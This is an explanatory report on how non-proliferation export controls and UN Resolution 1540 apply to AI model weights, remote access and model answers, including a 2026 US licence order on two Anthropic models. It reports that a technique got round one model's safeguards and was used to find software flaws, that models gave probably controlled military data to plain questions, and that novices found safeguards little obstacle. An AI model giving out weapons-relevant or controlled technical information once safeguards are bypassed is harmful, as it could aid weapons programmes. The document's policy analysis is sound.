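Many developing countries suspect that supplier states use non-proliferation as an excuse to keep technology from them. The preamble to Resolution 1540 addresses this concern by affirming that preventing proliferation "should not hamper international cooperation in materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes", but it adds that peaceful aims "should not be used as a cover for proliferation". The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar tension between Article III, which forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and Article X, which requires them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes.

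China has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which first adopted a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses in 2021. The 2024 version passed by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions, according to UN records. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports in *中国提交的决议再获高票通过 外交部：构筑“科技铁幕”不得人心* (2026) that the Assembly has now adopted the resolution for a fourth time. The 2021 text urges states not to keep restrictions incompatible with their obligations, "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations", so both sides can claim to comply already.

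In the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), a collection of government replies, China wrote that certain states were disrupting normal scientific exchanges under the pretext of controlling the "intangible transfer of technology". It complained of background checks, visa refusals and limits on study abroad, and accused the same states of abusing catch-all controls to block items that are not on any control list.

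Australia, which chairs the Australia Group, replied that the supplier groups provide the trust that makes trade in sensitive items possible. It said there was no evidence that cooperation in the groups had ever led a state to refuse an export for peaceful purposes. Members refuse an export only when their own licensing authorities see an unacceptable risk that it will end up in a weapons programme.

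Australia's claim is difficult to test because a refused buyer may have had peaceful plans and often cannot see the intelligence behind the decision. China's case also has a problem, since many of its examples, such as semiconductors and artificial intelligence, come from a wider technological rivalry and not just from efforts to stop weapons of mass destruction. China also restricts dual-use exports itself, and tightened its controls on those to Japan in January 2026 (University of Liège newsletter, 2026).

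Much of the dispute is about who writes the rules. China wants countries that import technology to help negotiate the control lists, and has suggested a universal body under the General Assembly for this. Australia objects that members would stop sharing sensitive information if states seeking weapons were in the room. Licensing officers would then know less about each buyer and might refuse more exports to be safe. Australia suggested that the UN could instead help more countries build their own export controls, with the 1540 Committee as one model. The supplier groups would still decide what goes on the lists that most of those countries copy.

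## Do the controls reach AI models and what they say about weapons?

An AI model can explain a technical subject and answer follow-up questions, which used to take a colleague or a teacher. A company that serves foreign users could transfer the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. More often, it keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users send questions. Even if the model itself needs no licence, one of its answers might, for example if the answer contains a design for a listed centrifuge part.

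### When the weights need a licence

In March 2026 Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI examined how existing control lists apply to AI. Model weights could count as software or as technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the word "models" in the standard definition of technical data has been in the US rules since at least 1996, so its drafters almost certainly did not have chatbots in mind.

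Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms mostly fail the "required" test for listed technology because they have so many uses. The same reasoning excludes most general-purpose models from the controls. A chatbot may contain some information about fermenter seals, but it can also draft contracts, and nobody could identify which part of its weights is responsible for a fermenter's ability to contain aerosols.

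A model that the fermenter company trained on its own test data to design those seals is much more likely to need a licence. Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. Raw data reveals little about purpose, but data selected and labelled for one task shows what the developer wanted the model to do. Such a model could also count as software "specially designed" for a listed item.

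A small model with one sensitive skill may therefore need a licence while a far more capable model with the same skill does not, which is a little odd. Brockmann defends this on practical grounds, arguing that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Catch-all controls cover part of the gap. They apply to an unlisted general-purpose model if a company knows that a customer wants it for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme.

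Developers also publish weights for anyone to download and pass on, and these usually fall under the public-domain exemption. In the United States, published software is outside the dual-use regulations, so their catch-all controls don't apply to it either. The exemption might not apply if a licence forbids users to share the weights.

The first upload of a model's weights is a harder case. In the H5N1 dispute, the Dutch authorities required a licence before publication because the information was not yet public. By that reasoning, a developer might need a licence to release weights that meet the "required" test, but anyone who copied them afterwards would not.

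Brockmann wants governments to publish guidance on when a model meets the "required" and "specially designed" tests. He also proposes new list entries for sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters for the related software and data, in the Wassenaar Arrangement or at EU level. He sees less of a gap for weapons of mass destruction, because the existing rules already set out when officials should refuse a licence.

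### When an answer is the export

In the fermenter example, the Brazilian customer with a login could open the drawing on the Munich server. Remote use of a chatbot does not obviously transfer the model's weights, because the user never sees them, but the user does receive the model's answers.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can be controlled technology under existing US law, because the legal definitions depend on the information's content, not its source. The Law Reform Institute and a specialist in US military export rules tested this by asking models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check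 whether the answers were right, and military data is a different category from the dual-use technology in the fermenter example.

Many answers repeat published information and are therefore exempt. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something no single source contains, which is similar to Enemark's worry about the H5N1 paper. A reply to one user is also not publication, even if anyone can use the model.

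According to the Just Security article, the company that runs the model is the most plausible exporter, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil liability for US export violations is strict, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model. This is a heavy burden because it can take an expert hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can falsify.

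The provider also seldom knows the purpose of a question, and most catch-all controls depend on knowing it. Wybitul (2025) observes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. Wybitul proposes that users prove credentials, such as membership of a research institution, before a model answers questions in a risky category such as advanced virology. This would work much like Enemark's permit for named scientists, but only where a provider controls access, since nobody checks the credentials of people who download open weights.

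### The American order of June 2026

The United States first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

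On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement extended to foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department imposed it through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export.

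Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports a more serious account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the technique made a cyber weapon operable.

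The letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against diverting American items to foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. It did not cite Resolution 1540, which focuses on keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, not on state intelligence services or programs for breaking into computers. Still, the same legal method could one day be used to control weapons knowledge.

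Even the ground that the department did cite fit poorly, because the military-intelligence rule names particular countries and the licence requirement applied to every foreign person. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked for the evidence behind the requirement and asked whether other models, including openly released ones, had the same capabilities.

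On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic brought Fable back with new filters to block more cybersecurity tasks. For a time the filters also diverted some routine coding work to an older model.

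The government kept the option of doing this again. Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that such letters need no formal approval from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

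Those tools have a limit. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the June letter, under a licence that let any business download the model and run it on its own machines.

### Is access an export?

Until June 2026, the US position was fairly settled. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone does not "release" it. On that view, the model's weights would be released to an Anthropic engineer who works on them directly, but not to a customer who types questions.

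According to the essay, the government is likely to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can copy much of a model's ability through its answers, the distinction between using the model and obtaining it is less clear.

But the US already accepts a similar risk with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Object code is outside the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer sends, so the risk of it would more easily justify limits on bulk use than a ban on every foreign user.

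Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, the answer is arguably technology, and the user has clearly received it. This would justify controls on some answers. To justify cutting off all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter named the models but no category of answer, and did not identify the controlled items those answers might help to make.

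Under the existing rules, remote access alone is probably not an export, but a particular answer can be. No court had ruled on this when the order ended. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The order the company wanted blocked was withdrawn a week later, which made a ruling on the main question less likely.

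Congress has considered settling the matter by statute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of items under its jurisdiction. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

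### If a non-state actor asks for weapons help

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires states to have and enforce laws against trying to make a chemical weapon. If a member of an armed group asks a commercial chatbot for help with such a weapon, the conversation could be evidence of an attempt, though a single question would rarely prove it.

Paragraph 2 also covers assistance. A court cannot punish a model, so any liability for its answer would fall on the company or its staff. The resolution does not define what a helper must know, but national criminal law usually requires some knowledge of the crime. A company that unwittingly helped a stranger would rarely meet that standard. If its staff reviewed the account, understood what the user was doing and left the account open, a charge of assistance would be far more plausible.

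Paragraph 3 requires effective export controls on listed technology. If an AI model's answer contains such technology and the user is abroad, the state should treat the answer as an export, just as it would an emailed drawing. If the user and the company are in the same country, there is normally no export, however dangerous the answer. A deemed-export rule would change that only for foreign users. Much useful help would also be on no control list, such as an explanation of a textbook passage or advice on why an experiment failed.

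The duty to account for and secure related materials could apply to model weights that count as listed technology, but most general-purpose weights do not. No paragraph of the resolution expressly requires states to make developers test their models, refuse dangerous questions, check users' identities or report users to the police. A state could impose any of these duties under its own law, and might find paragraph 2 hard to enforce without some of them.

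The safeguards that keep a model from giving users weapons information therefore come mostly from its developer. Companies train models to refuse, filter questions and answers, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. For Fable, Anthropic requires customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. It also says that perfect resistance to such attempts does not currently appear possible. When a model's weights are public, users can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring.

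### How much do models help novices?

Two studies from 2026 give rather different answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, the other only the internet. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of a virology laboratory's work.

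In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have helped substantially or hindered slightly.

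Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Most participants said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty.

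The contrast fits what Bromley and Maletta found in older proliferation cases, where data was often of little use without practical skill. But neither study involved making a weapon, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the trial's result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with one today.

### Gene sequences

A digital gene sequence is a text file that records the order of the chemical units in a piece of DNA or RNA. The supplier groups' lists cover physical materials, including dangerous pathogens and some of their genetic material. The file could count as technology if somebody needs it to produce a listed organism, but the public-domain exemption applies to the many sequences that scientists have published in open databases. An unpublished sequence for an altered virus would be harder to classify.

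In *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, Brockmann and Héau (2025) note that classifying technology is often harder than comparing a machine with a list of specifications. For DNA sequences, governments can also intervene when someone tries to turn a sequence file into DNA, because that step takes equipment and materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer, which an online database cannot do for an anonymous download.

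### The 1540 Committee and AI

The 1540 Committee does not appear to have said publicly how the resolution applies to model weights, remote access to models or the answers models give. When the Security Council discussed the Committee's work in March 2026, members spoke of "rapid technological change", according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), the newsletter of the UN disarmament office's 1540 support unit. That phrase is too general to count as an interpretation of paragraph 3.

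The support unit, which is part of the UN secretariat, not the Committee, has been more active. In September 2025 it became a partner in 1540 TechHorizon, a project led by the University of Warwick that brings together AI researchers and export control specialists. At a symposium in June 2026, participants discussed AI and intangible transfers, and contributors presented proposals for a set of articles. None of this creates obligations for states.

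The unit has also proposed an AI tool to help national authorities enforce the existing controls by identifying controlled items and spotting proliferation risks. In June 2026 it was still looking for partners and money to build the tool. South Korea already has a similar system for nuclear exports, which makes a first classification of the many items that go into power plants and research reactors.
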